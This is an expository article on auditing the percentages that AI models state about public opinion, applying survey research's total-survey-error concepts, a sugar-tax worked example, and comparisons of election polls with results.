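# Auditing what language models say the public thinks, with the error concepts of survey research

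## What a claim about "most people" means, and how pollsters classify error

When a user asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini what people in some country think of a policy, the reply often contains a majority ("most people support it") or a percentage. Pollsters publish the same kinds of claims after questioning a sample of people, and survey research, the discipline behind polling, has long classified the ways in which the resulting figures can be wrong. An assistant produces its percentage without questioning anyone. It uses a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and sometimes a web search. Auditing the percentage means comparing it with a survey of real people and using the pollsters' classification to look for the sources of any gap.

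### What "most people" leaves open

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Do most people in this country support a tax on sugary drinks?" and it says yes. Nobody could check that reply, because it leaves out several things a pollster must decide before questioning anyone.

"People in this country" could mean all residents, all adults, all citizens, or the smaller group who vote. The group that a claim is about is its *target population*, such as all adults living in the United States in June 2026. The definition includes a date because opinion changes, and a model's training data may end before that date. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compares a large US survey with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model whose training data ends in October 2023. Question wording also matters, since more people may well support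 a tax on sugary drinks "to pay for school meals" than the same tax with no stated purpose. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026), a review of the statistics of model-generated survey data, defines the human side of any comparison "under a stated population, time, and questionnaire protocol". Without those details, there is no single correct number to check the assistant's claim against.

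Whether "most people" support the tax can also depend on whether people with no opinion are counted. Say a good survey of adults finds 45% for the tax, 35% against it and 20% undecided. "Most people support it" is false of everyone surveyed, but true of those with an opinion, since 45 out of 80, or 56%, support it. Both bases are legitimate. Someone forecasting a referendum has a reason to drop the undecided, who may not vote, while a minister who wants to know how much backing the tax has should probably keep them in. If an assistant just answers "yes", the reader can't tell which base the answer refers to.

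The word "most" is also vague. Logic textbooks treat it as a synonym for "more than half", but ordinary speakers don't quite, according to evidence the linguists Denić and Szymanik collect in *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?* Writers very rarely use "most" for shares between 50% and 55%, and they use it most often for shares of 80% to 85%. In one experiment, the average participant began to accept it at 53%. So even on the more favorable base, 56% is near the bottom of the word's normal range, and a reader of "most people support the tax" could reasonably picture a far larger majority.

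Percentages are easier to audit than words, provided they cover every answer. A model's *stated distribution* is the set of percentages it gives in its text for how a population divides over the answers to a question, such as 45% for, 35% against and 20% undecided. The *reference survey* is the survey of people that an auditor compares with the stated distribution to check it.

### From a population to a published percentage

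A reference survey has errors too. *Total survey error* is the difference between a survey's estimate and the true value in the target population, which researchers break down by source. It includes random error, which would vary if the pollster repeated the survey, and bias, which would push the estimate in the same direction every time. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2023) organises its guidance on judging survey methods around four sources of error: coverage, sampling, nonresponse and measurement.

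The sources of error are easiest to understand by following one possible respondent through a real survey. Pew Research Center's *2025 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2025) describes a survey of US adults that drew its sample from a list of postal addresses. A woman who rents a room above a shop might receive an invitation if her room is on the list. If it isn't, she has no chance of being included, however large the survey is. This is *coverage error*, which arises when part of the target population has no chance of inclusion. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) point out in *balance*, a guide to survey-weighting software, that for many surveys the list is now in effect the people with internet access.

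If her address is on the list, a random draw decides whether the pollster writes to her. A different draw would have picked different people and given a slightly different result. This variation is called *sampling error*, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

Next she has to answer. Pew's contractor mailed an invitation to an online questionnaire, later sent a paper version to people who had not replied, and also offered a telephone number. Of the 5,022 people who took part, 2,349 did so online, 2,331 on paper and 342 by phone. She may still ignore all of these options. *Nonresponse error* arises when people who don't answer differ from people who do. A low response rate is a warning, but the size of the bias depends on that difference, so if the two groups think alike, the bias is small. She might also answer most of the questionnaire but skip the question about the tax. *The Anatomy and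 Evolution of Survey Error*, an economics paper, counts a missing person (unit nonresponse) and a missing answer (item nonresponse) as separate sources of error. It is easy to lump skipped questions together with considered answers of "I'm undecided" in a results table, which brings back the problem of the base.

A well-known polling failure had two of these errors, and its large sample corrected neither. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, polled 10 million people about the presidential election, got about 2.4 million replies (24%) and predicted a decisive win for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. The magazine had drawn its names from its own readers, telephone lists and club memberships, which left out many poorer voters. The poll is usually used to illustrate this coverage error. But Sarig and colleagues cite later research that attributes most of the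 failure to nonresponse, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to mail the form back.

Even when a person answers a survey question, *measurement error* can come from the question itself, the answer options, the mode of asking (a live interviewer or a sheet of paper), false answers or inattention. In its published polling standards, ABC News describes an April 2025 poll that invited 3,654 members of a standing panel and got 2,529 completed interviews. The pollsters then removed 63 people who had skipped at least half the questions or rushed through, and two more who gave an age under 18.

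Pollsters measure the effect of wording with a *split-ballot experiment*, in which random halves of a sample get different wordings of one question. Apart from chance, any difference between the halves must come from the wording. That difference may not be an *error*, since both wordings may be fair and there may be no true level of support independent of how the question is asked. Smith (2011), in *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective*, wanted survey researchers either to reserve "error" for gaps between a true and a measured value, or to rename the whole framework "variation". For the same reason, a model and a survey should be asking the same question before anyone calls the model's figure of 56% wrong.

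The last step is to adjust for differences between the sample and the population. *Weighting* counts some answers more than others so that the sample matches known population shares. Suppose graduates are 35% of adults but half of the respondents, and that 60% of graduates and 35% of everyone else support the tax. The raw result is 47.5%. If each graduate counts as 0.7 of a person (0.35 ÷ 0.5) and each non-graduate as 1.3, the estimate falls to about 44%. *Poststratification* gives the same number by estimating opinion in each group and averaging the groups by their census shares (0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 35). Real polls adjust for many more variables. The ABC News list includes age, race, education, region, income, past vote and party identification, and the target for party identification comes from the same Pew survey that mailed the paper forms.

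Weighting can correct a sample only on characteristics for which the pollster has population figures. If graduates who answer surveys favor the tax more than graduates who don't, weighting by education won't remove that bias. Weighting also can't make up for groups that are missing from the sample altogether. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to describe North America but has surveyed only the United States. No adjustment will make that sample represent Canadians.

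### Why the margin of error covers sampling alone

Published polls usually carry a margin of error. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) explains it with a state poll in which 58% approve of the governor, plus or minus 3 percentage points. The pollster is fairly confident that a survey of every adult in the state would have found between 55% and 61% approval. The confidence level is normally 95%, which means that about 95 of 100 such samples would give an interval containing the result of surveying every adult.

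For a simple random sample the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share giving the answer and *n* is the number of respondents. With 5,022 respondents and *p* at one half, where the margin is widest, this gives 1.4 points. Pew Research Center's *Sample sizes and margins of error, 2025 National Public Opinion Reference Survey* (2025) gives 1.9. Samples as polls actually draw and weight them are less precise than simple random ones of the same size, and careful pollsters build the loss into the published figure. Subgroups do worse again. In the following year's round, Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) puts the margin at 1.8 points for all 5,511 respondents and 8.5 points for the 230 Asian adults among them.

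The formula doesn't account for errors from the address list, the discarded letters or the wording. It covers only sampling error, which the pollster creates by drawing a sample. Because the design fixes each address's chance of selection, the pollster can use probability theory to calculate how much results would vary over repeated draws, without knowing the true answer. To calculate the error from nonresponse, the pollster would need the answers of the people who didn't respond. Groves and Lyberg's 2010 review, *Total survey error*, notes that a survey can be designed to estimate some of the other components, but that the burden is large and most surveys don't do it. AAPOR holds that nobody can measure a poll's overall margin of error.

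Readers take the published margin of error for a poll's total error. In *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*, Kennedy (2024), a pollster at Pew, complains that the margin leads readers to think the other errors don't exist, and that it usually understates the total error as a result.

The margin also assumes a sample in which everyone had a known, non-zero chance of selection. An assistant has no sample, so if it replies "56%, plus or minus 3", the 3 points can describe the poll that the figure came from, if there was one, but not the assistant's reliability.

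### Opinions, simulated people and stated percentages

Total survey error can still help in auditing language models, but *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force report (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), warns that it needs adapting. One obstacle is that research comparing language models with opinion surveys examines several different things, often under the same names.

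The field's starting point is usually Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. Pollsters had already spent a decade trying to read public opinion off social media. The new idea was to have a model, OpenAI's GPT-3, play the respondents. The researchers took thousands of real participants in US surveys, turned each one's demographic details into a short first-person description, and let the model carry on from there. For the sugar tax, a prompt in that style might run:

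> Politically, I am a moderate. I am a woman. I am 52 years old and I did not go to college. When a pollster asks whether I support or oppose a tax on sugary drinks, I answer:

The researcher records the answer, repeats the question with the next description, and finally adds up the answers like a poll. The people described are *simulated respondents*, and Argyle and colleagues called the method "silicon sampling". They meant it to correct a known skew in the model's default mix of voices, which arises because people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. Taking the descriptions from a representative survey corrects the mix, much as poststratification does. In Argyle and colleagues' notation, the vote share is P(V|B), the chance of a vote given a backstory, averaged over backstories in their true proportions. The correction works only if the model gets P(V|B) right for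 each kind of person.

Early results were encouraging. When GPT-3 and human partisans each listed words to describe the two US parties, human judges believed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be written by humans. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes the doubts that soon followed. Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated samples can misrepresent the variation within a population, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that answers depended on the order and labels of the options. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tried two ways of simulating respondents with a newer model, GPT 5.4, and the results of both still diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

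A separate line of work began with Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys to nine models and, in the basic version, described no respondent at all:

> Do you support or oppose a tax on sugary drinks? A. Support. B. Oppose. C. Not sure. Answer:

This asks for an opinion that the model expresses as its own. (The researchers say they don't think models have opinions and speak of them only for brevity.) The researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, rather than just the letter it produced. Before a model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Say it gives 0.54 to "A", 0.27 to "B", 0.09 to "C" and the remaining 0.10 to everything else. Dropping everything else and rescaling the three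 to sum to 100% gives 60%, 30% and 10%. This is the *token-probability distribution*. It has the same form as a poll result but isn't a claim about anybody. One of the models put more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden, so its answers were lopsided, but it had not told a user that 99% of Americans approved of him. Santurkar and colleagues doubted that a model's own answers ought to match the public's.

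The stated distribution needs a question that is openly about other people:

> What percentage of adults living in the United States support a tax on sugary drinks, what percentage oppose it, and what percentage are undecided? Give three numbers that add up to 100.

This method uses the text of the model's reply as the data. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, call it "verbalizing" the distribution and compare it with using token probabilities and sampled answers. Gong and colleagues show that a small change in the prompt can be enough to switch from sampling answers to verbalizing the distribution. They ran one template, which asks the model to represent the opinion of "an individual selected at random" from a group, twenty times for each question and group. Their other template asks for "the distribution of opinions"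 in the same group, and they ran it once for each combination of question, group and prompt version.

Simulated answers and stated percentages are different outputs, even when the prompts are similar. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) instructed a model to give answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. The model gave A in all 200 calls when asked for one answer at a time, but gave 70 and 30 when asked for the distribution. In a test with described people and real survey questions, 57% of the person-and-question pairs returned the same answer in all fifty repetitions. So a finding that simulated respondents agree with one another too much doesn't show that the model's stated percentages are too lopsided. Benchmark comparisons tend to find that the stated percentages are closer to survey results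 than the simulated answers are.

Hou and Wang class a stated distribution as an aggregate prediction. It also has no individual records behind it, so nobody can re-weight it or look up how supporters of the tax answered another question.

Labels in the literature are a poor guide to which object a paper has tested. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting survey answers out of models, including one called "Verbalized Distribution". In their version, the model gives percentages for how *one described person* might answer and the researchers then average over people, so the method is a kind of simulated respondent despite its name.

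The nearest human counterpart to a stated distribution is a *second-order belief*, which is what a person thinks other people think. Meister and colleagues collected some by asking crowd workers to estimate how groups such as Democrats or Republicans had answered the same questions. For some purposes, these estimates are a fairer benchmark than the survey results, because people must also guess at the views of a public they have never surveyed.

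### Measuring the gap

Two measures of distance recur in this research. The first, *total variation distance*, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It equals the share of responses that would have to move to make the distributions equal. Suppose the reference survey has 45% for, 35% against and 20% undecided, and the model's estimates are 55%, 30% and 15%. The differences are 10, 5 and 5 points, so the distance is half of 20, or 10 points.

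That measure ignores how far the misplaced share has to move. Suppose everyone in a survey picks "a great deal" on a four-step scale that runs down to "not at all". A model that puts everyone one step away, at "a fair amount", and a model that puts everyone at "not at all" both get the worst possible score. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the *Wasserstein distance*, which multiplies each misplaced share by the number of steps it must move. With this measure, the first model is off by 1 step and the second by 3.

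Neither measure determines how to treat the undecided. A model might state 56% for the tax, 44% against and nobody undecided. Against the survey's 45, 35 and 20, the differences are 11, 9 and 20, so the model is 20 points out. If the survey's percentages are recalculated without the undecided, the model is right to within a rounding error. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the distance and compare them separately, but keep a final option such as "Neither" and place it at the middle of the scale.

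## Theory: splitting a model's error into parts

An 11-point distance between a stated distribution and the truth doesn't show how the error arose. The model may have misused good polls or accurately repeated a bad one. A better model would help only in the first case.

Take one answer option, support for the sugar tax. Let *S* be the share the assistant states, *T* the true share in the target population, and *E* the share that the evidence available to the assistant supports. Then

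$$S - T = (S - E) + (E - T)$$

The *handling error*, *S* − *E*, arises between the evidence and the reply. The *evidence error*, *E* − *T*, would remain even if the assistant used all its evidence perfectly.

Suppose 45% of adults support the tax today. The only published poll, from October 2023, found 52%, and the assistant's answer is 56%. The total error of 11 points is then 4 points of handling error plus 7 points of evidence error.

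Both terms divide further. Say true support in October 2023 was 49%, so the poll was 3 points too high, and opinion has fallen by 4 points since. Say also that the assistant, asked the same thing many times, gives 57% on average, so this particular reply was 1 point below its usual level. In full:

$$56-45 = (56-57)+(57-52)+(52-49)+(49-45) = -1+5+3+4$$

A poll that asked a slightly different question, or that covered only voters, would add another term to the evidence error.

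*E* is obvious when there is only one poll, but with forty polls of mixed quality, it is the estimate a careful analyst would reach from the same material, and two careful analysts could disagree. Their choice of *E* moves error from one term to the other without changing the total, so auditors should write down their *E* before they look at the model's reply. *E* will often be a range, because outsiders usually can't list what a commercial model's training text contains.

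*T* is a problem too, because the auditor has only a reference survey, with a result *R*. What the auditor can compute is

$$S - R = (S - T) - (R - T)$$

so any error that the reply shares with the reference survey cancels. Suppose the assistant repeats last year's figure from the same polling series, and the same sort of people ignored the invitation in both years. Both figures could be 7 points too high and agree perfectly. An auditor who wants to catch that needs a reference survey with different weaknesses from those of the polls the model is likely to have learned from.

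### Four routes to a percentage

A percentage can get into an answer as a remembered poll, a retrieved poll, an inference from how people write, or a guess.

A *remembered poll* is a figure that the model reproduces from its training text. News reports contain many polls on familiar questions. The evidence error is the poll's own error plus any change in opinion since. Journalists may add to this error if they report surprising polls more often than dull ones. Handling error occurs when the model blends several polls, attaches a figure to the wrong year or country, or leaves out undecided respondents.

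In research on simulated respondents, testing a model on a poll question whose result was in its training text shows little about whether it can predict the answers of people nobody has questioned, because it may remember the result. Hou and Wang make the same point about models that receive interview transcripts. If the transcript already contains an answer to an equivalent question, the task tests retrieval, even though it appears to test prediction.

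A user who asks what most people think wants the right number, so an auditor of stated percentages has no reason to mark down a correct figure because it was in the model's training data. Memorization does limit how far the result generalizes, because accuracy on questions that pollsters repeat every year is weak evidence of accuracy on questions they have never asked. It's therefore worth recording, for every question, whether someone had published a result before the model's training data ended.

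A *retrieved poll* is one the assistant finds through a web search when the user asks a question. This route is the easiest to audit, because the auditor can read the source page and calculate the handling error by subtracting the poll's figure from the assistant's. The poll can also be recent. But the evidence now depends on the search engine's ranking, and a campaign group's poll with a loaded question may rank above a careful one. The assistant can also take the wrong row of a table, or present a figure for likely voters as a figure for all adults.

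Where no poll exists, a model may still have learned from thousands of posts, articles and comments about sugar taxes, and the share it gives may reflect the balance of opinion in them. This *inference from how people write* can be wrong because some people write and others don't. It is also subject to a kind of measurement error, because a post isn't an answer to a survey question. Someone who complains online about the price of soft drinks hasn't said whether they support the tax. People without an opinion rarely write about the subject, so the 20% who are undecided would tend to be undercounted.

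When a model has almost no relevant text to draw on, it still produces a number if the prompt requires one. Such a *guess* can be sensible, such as 45% support for a tax when similar taxes get 40% to 50% in neighboring countries. But a single figure hides the wide range that the evidence supports. The wording of the prompt and the tendencies a model acquired in later training probably have the most influence in this case, because there is so little evidence to counter them.

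A model can produce a figure such as "about 56%" in several ways, and the figure alone doesn't show which it used. It can also combine them in one reply, for example by adjusting an old poll to follow a trend. To investigate this, an auditor can switch off web search and ask again, compare questions that have published polls with questions that don't, and check whether a cited poll exists and contains the figure. Even when a model cites a poll, it may have produced the number some other way.

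### Survey errors and their counterparts

The total survey error framework divides errors into representation errors, which concern whom researchers talk to, and measurement errors, which concern what they learn from those conversations (*3.3 The total survey error framework*, in the digital social research textbook Bit by Bit). Representation errors include coverage, sampling and nonresponse errors, as well as *adjustment error*, which arises when weighting fails to correct the sample or distorts it further. Measurement errors include *processing error*, which arises when the pollster codes, enters and edits the answers.

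| In a survey | Counterpart in a stated percentage | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: some people have no chance of selection | Some people write nothing that reaches the training text | A published poll can still include those people |
| Sampling: a random draw picks the respondents | Replies vary from run to run | Runs vary around the model's own average, with no draw from the population |
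| Nonresponse: some people don't answer | Some groups are online but silent on the topic; some prompts get a refusal | A refusal removes the whole estimate, while a missing respondent removes one answer |
| Measurement: wording, options and mode affect answers | Prompt wording, answer options and language affect the figure | The prompt asks about other people, so the model has no attitude of its own to misreport |
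| Weighting: the pollster matches the sample to census shares | Training text and search results contribute in some implicit mix | Outsiders can't read the weights or reset them |
| Processing: staff code and edit the answers | Safety and preference training alter the replies | A pollster can keep the raw answers, while training changes the model itself |

Nonresponse has two counterparts that are best kept separate. The first is a group's silence, which can bias the figure. The second is an assistant's refusal to answer, which leaves no figure to check. If the assistant refuses mainly on contested questions, its accuracy on the rest will make it look more accurate than it is.

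Some of the evidence that prompt wording matters comes from simulated respondents. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (2025) ran more than 167,000 simulated interviews on nine models, using questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. It changed the phrasing or the answer options in ten ways and found that the models' answers were sensitive to these changes. People also react to wording, but a model can react to changes that a human respondent would hardly notice.

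Implicit weighting is harder to observe, and the best illustration here also comes from simulated people. *Survey Respondent Surrogates* (2024) drew repeated samples of an imaginary US population from GPT. Gender and average age matched the real population of 2020, but the samples had too many Black people and too many highly educated people. This happened even when the model's information about the true census shares was accurate, so it is handling error in the terms used above.

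After a model has learned from a large body of text, it goes through safety and preference training. Safety training makes it decline or soften some replies, and preference training makes it more likely to produce the kind of reply that people rate highly. Either could push the percentages it states in a consistent direction.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) suggests how large such a push might be. Suchecki and Florès described 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey, from 28 countries, to two models and compared the models' answers with the participants' own. Of the participants, 33.2% called themselves "quite interested" in politics, but Gemini 2.5 Flash chose that answer for 79.7% and GPT-5-mini for 88.6%. The simulated participants also reported more worry about climate change than the real ones. These shifts fit earlier evidence that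 preference training moves survey answers toward socially desirable positions. Suchecki and Florès don't claim to have shown that it did so here, because their design can't separate the effects of what the model learned from text, the description in the prompt, the inference from one to the other, and the later training. They also cite a comparison on Pew panel questions in which models without the later training came closer to the human distributions.

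However, the 79.7% is a tally of simulated answers, not a percentage that Gemini *stated*. Treating later training as processing error in stated percentages is therefore plausible but unproven. The cleanest test would be to ask one model the same question about the public before and after that training.

### Errors that cancel

Two of these counterparts, implicit weights and wrong beliefs about groups, can offset each other. Hou and Wang give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 30% of one group and 70% of the other give a certain answer, so the true total is 50%. A simulation gives the first group 70% of the weight and overstates both groups' shares by 10 points, at 40% and 80%. Its total is 0.70 × 40 + 0.30 × 80, or 52%.

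That looks like a small error of 2 points. It is the sum of two large ones. The wrong group sizes contribute

$$(0.70-0.50)\times 40 + (0.30-0.50)\times 80 = -8$$

and the wrong group answers contribute +10. Someone who notices the wrong group sizes and corrects them will get 60%, which is 10 points off. So a correction can be right in itself and still leave the total much worse.

(The split isn't unique. Hou and Wang change the group sizes first and the answers second. In the opposite order, the same example gives −8 and +10 again, because both groups happen to be overstated equally, but in general the two parts come out differently, so analysts need to report which order they used.)

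The total can also be correct even though the model misses a difference between groups. If a model puts two equal-sized groups at 50% each when the true figures are 30% and 70%, the total is right, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by 40 points.

Hou and Wang wrote these examples for simulated respondents, whose groups a researcher can see. A stated percentage isn't broken down by group, but an auditor can ask for each group's figure separately (what share of graduates support the tax, and what share of everyone else?). The auditor can then average the replies, weighted by each group's census share, and compare the result with the stated total. The two may well differ, because the model generates each figure separately and nothing forces them to add up. Agreement would show only that the figures are consistent, so each group's figure also needs to be checked against the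 reference survey.

### Why repeated runs give no margin of error

Suppose an auditor asks the sugar-tax question fifty times and gets replies from 53% to 59%. This spread shows how much the assistant's replies vary around the model's own average. Reporting it as "56%, plus or minus 3" would be misleading, because a poll's margin rests on each address's known chance of selection, and no selection design links the model's average to the population.

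For the average of *M* independent simulated answers, Hou and Wang write the expected squared error as

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M} + b^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the single answers and *b* is the gap between the model's own average and the truth. More runs shrink the first part and leave *b* alone. They then calculate what happens when the true share is 45% and the model produces a supporter half the time. With 100 answers, a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the truth 81.4% of the time. With 1,000 answers it does so 10.9% of the time. The extra answers make the interval narrower, and it closes in on the wrong number.

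*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) presents a method for choosing how many simulated answers to use. Too many give overly narrow confidence sets that often miss the truth, while too few give sets too wide to be useful.

A model asked for a percentage can reply "56%" every time, with no spread, and still be 11 points off. The spread over runs also doesn't measure how much people disagree with one another. When Suchecki and Florès gave GPT-5-mini the same descriptions repeatedly, the variation between runs was 12% of the variation that remained among real people after accounting for everything in the descriptions.

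Asking several models isn't a way out either, since models that learned from the same news reports could all repeat the same bad poll.

Repeated runs do measure the smallest term in the sugar-tax example, the −1 difference between one reply and the model's average. If single replies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 25 independent runs has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the auditor won't mistake an odd reply for a bias.

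Variance budgets more generally have the same blind spot. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) borrows from total survey error to split up the variation in scores when researchers evaluate language models, and calls the result Total Evaluation Error. On 141 safety questions, the panel of three judges that graded the answers contributed 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording less than 0.5%. So money spent on more judges would have steadied those scores far more than money spent on more prompts. Whether the judges were *correct* is a separate matter, which the paper says requires outside data. (Nobody should carry the tiny share for prompt wording over to opinion questions, which are a different task.)

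### How a huge record can be worth 400 people

In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) derived an identity showing that a large sample guarantees little about the accuracy of an estimate. This matters for training text, which is attractive as evidence of public opinion because it contains the words of an enormous number of people.

Take a population of *N* people. Let *Y* be 1 for each person who supports the tax and 0 for everyone else, and let *R* be 1 for each person whose opinion is on record and 0 for the rest. The recorded fraction *f* is the average of *R*. Support among the recorded people is the average of *R* × *Y* over the whole population, divided by *f*. Subtracting true support gives the error:

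$$\bar{Y}_{\text{recorded}} - \bar{Y} = \frac{\overline{RY} - f\,\bar{Y}}{f} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. Call the correlation ρ. Since *R* takes only the values 0 and 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Substituting this gives

$$\bar{Y}_{\text{recorded}} - \bar{Y} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_Y$$

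The error depends on the correlation between being recorded and holding the opinion, the fraction of the population recorded, and how divided the population is. This follows from algebra, so it holds however the record came about.

Suppose the population is 250 million adults who split 50-50, so that σ<sub>Y</sub> is 0.5. The record covers 1% of them, or 2.5 million people, and the correlation is 0.005. The error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample has a standard error of σ<sub>Y</sub>/√*n*, which equals 2.5 points when *n* is about 400, so the record of 2.5 million people is about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

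Here, a correlation of 0.005 means that 1.05% of supporters and 0.95% of opponents are on record, a difference nobody would notice by reading the posts. Yet it is far larger than random selection would typically produce. Under random selection, the correlation is zero on average and has a typical size of 1/√*N*, which is about 0.00006 for 250 million people.

In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with official counts of US adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey, run by Facebook and the Delphi research group, had about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 every two weeks. In May 2021 these two overestimated uptake by 17 and 14 points respectively. The third, an Axios-Ipsos panel with only about 1,000 responses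 a week, gave reliable estimates. By their analysis, a survey of 250,000 people can be no more accurate than a random sample of 10. In Meng's identity, a correlation of roughly 0.01 is enough for the 17-point error.

The practical lesson is that small, carefully designed probability surveys tend to have less total error than very large surveys without random selection, as a reader comments in *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. Survey estimates of vaccination are unusually easy to check because officials count doses. There is no official count of opinions on a sugar tax, so an error of the same size there could go unnoticed.

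For training text, the identity is only an analogy. Nobody knows *f* or ρ for opinions on a sugar tax. The identity also treats each person as either recorded or unrecorded, whereas one person may have written a thousand posts and another a single comment. And a language model doesn't average posts. A news report about a good poll of 1,000 people may affect the stated percentage more than a million posts do, so the identity is most relevant where the model infers opinion from how people write. Even there, it can't be used to calculate the error, but it does show that adding more text of the same kind may not make the percentage more accurate. A slight correlation between whether people write and what they think can outweigh the benefit of many extra writers.

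### What carries over from simulated surveys

*Total Simulated Survey Error* (Sen, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) adapts total survey error to simulated respondents. Suchecki and Florès describe its framework, TS2E, as following a simulation through its lifecycle and attributing error to the stages of its design. The paper's case study concerns vote choice in the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. The design choice with the strongest and most consistent effect on performance was whether each person's description included attitudes, such as party identification and ideology.

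Much of the measurement side should also apply to percentages that a model states. A researcher who asks a model for a distribution still has to choose the model, the question wording, the answer options and a rule for turning the reply into numbers. Attributing error to stages is also useful, because an auditor can change one of those choices, hold the others fixed and see how much the percentage changes.

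The representation side applies poorly to stated percentages. In a simulated survey, researchers choose whom to describe and can take the descriptions from a representative sample. For a stated percentage, they only name a population, and the model implicitly weights the groups within it. The finding about party identification therefore doesn't apply directly, because the prompt doesn't describe a person whose party could be added. The closest equivalent is to ask separately about Democrats, Republicans and independents, then average the answers using each group's known share of the population. This replaces at least some of the implicit weights with explicit ones.

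A framework for stated percentages also has to include the source poll's errors, which simulation researchers try to keep out. If the assistant got its 56% from a poll, the poll's coverage, nonresponse and wording errors are part of the assistant's error.

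## Survey evidence: how wrong the reference surveys can be

An 11-point gap between an assistant's figure and a reference survey includes the survey's own error. On most opinion questions nobody can measure that error, because nobody knows the true share. Elections are an exception, since pollsters ask people how they will vote and officials soon count the votes.

### Election polls against election results

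*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compares 4,221 polls from the last three weeks before 608 state-level US elections, held between 1998 and 2014, with the election results. Each error is the difference between the Republican share in the poll and in the vote, counting only the two main parties and leaving out undecided respondents. The *root mean square error* (the square root of the average squared error) was 3.5 percentage points. A poll of 800 people usually carries a margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 points, which implies a root mean square error of about 1.8 points, so the actual error was about twice the nominal error.

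(The two 3.5s are easy to confuse. A 95% margin is about twice the root mean square error, so a margin that matched the actual errors would have been close to 7 points.)

| Election | Actual error (points) | Error expected from random sampling | Share of 95% intervals containing the result | Average error shared by all polls of one election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
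| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President (by state) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

Polls in the same election tended to miss in the same direction, although over the whole period they didn't favor either party. The last column gives the average size of this shared error. Averaging many polls removes the scatter between them but not the shared error. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest this happens because pollsters fail to reach the same kinds of people, correct for it in similar ways and use similar rules to guess who will vote. In 2016, Donald Trump beat the forecasts by only about 2 points, but the polls had erred in the same direction across states, and he carried nearly all the key swing states.

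These figures give only a rough guide to the error in opinion surveys. Pollsters who survey all adults don't have to predict who will vote, which removes one important source of shared error. But questions about a vote are probably less sensitive to wording than questions about a policy. Pollsters also find out when they have called an election wrong and can change their methods, whereas polls on a sugar tax can be 6 points off for years without anyone noticing.

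"Twice the margin" is not a general rule, because a larger sample shrinks the margin but not the bias. A reader made this objection in a comment on the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026), and Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the study, agreed. Another comment there describes newer work on 6,375 polls of US Senate elections from 1990 to 2022, which found a trend toward smaller but more uniform errors. If polls increasingly share the same errors, the disagreement between them is a poorer guide to how wrong they are.

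### What nonresponse could hide

Comparing past polls with election results shows how wrong polls have been on average. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls*, ask how wrong a single poll could be, given that some people didn't answer it.

Let *r* be the response rate and *m* the share of respondents who support a candidate. Respondents contribute *r* × *m* to the true share. Non-respondents make up the remaining 1 − *r* of the population, and the poll contains no information about them. If none of them supports the candidate, the true share is *rm*, and if all of them do, it is *rm* + (1 − *r*). The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, *rm* + (1 − *r*)/2. The *total margin of error* is the square root of the largest possible mean square error of that estimate:

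$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{N}+(1-r)^2}$$

where *N* is the number of respondents. The first term comes from sampling and shrinks with more interviews. The second comes from nonresponse and doesn't.

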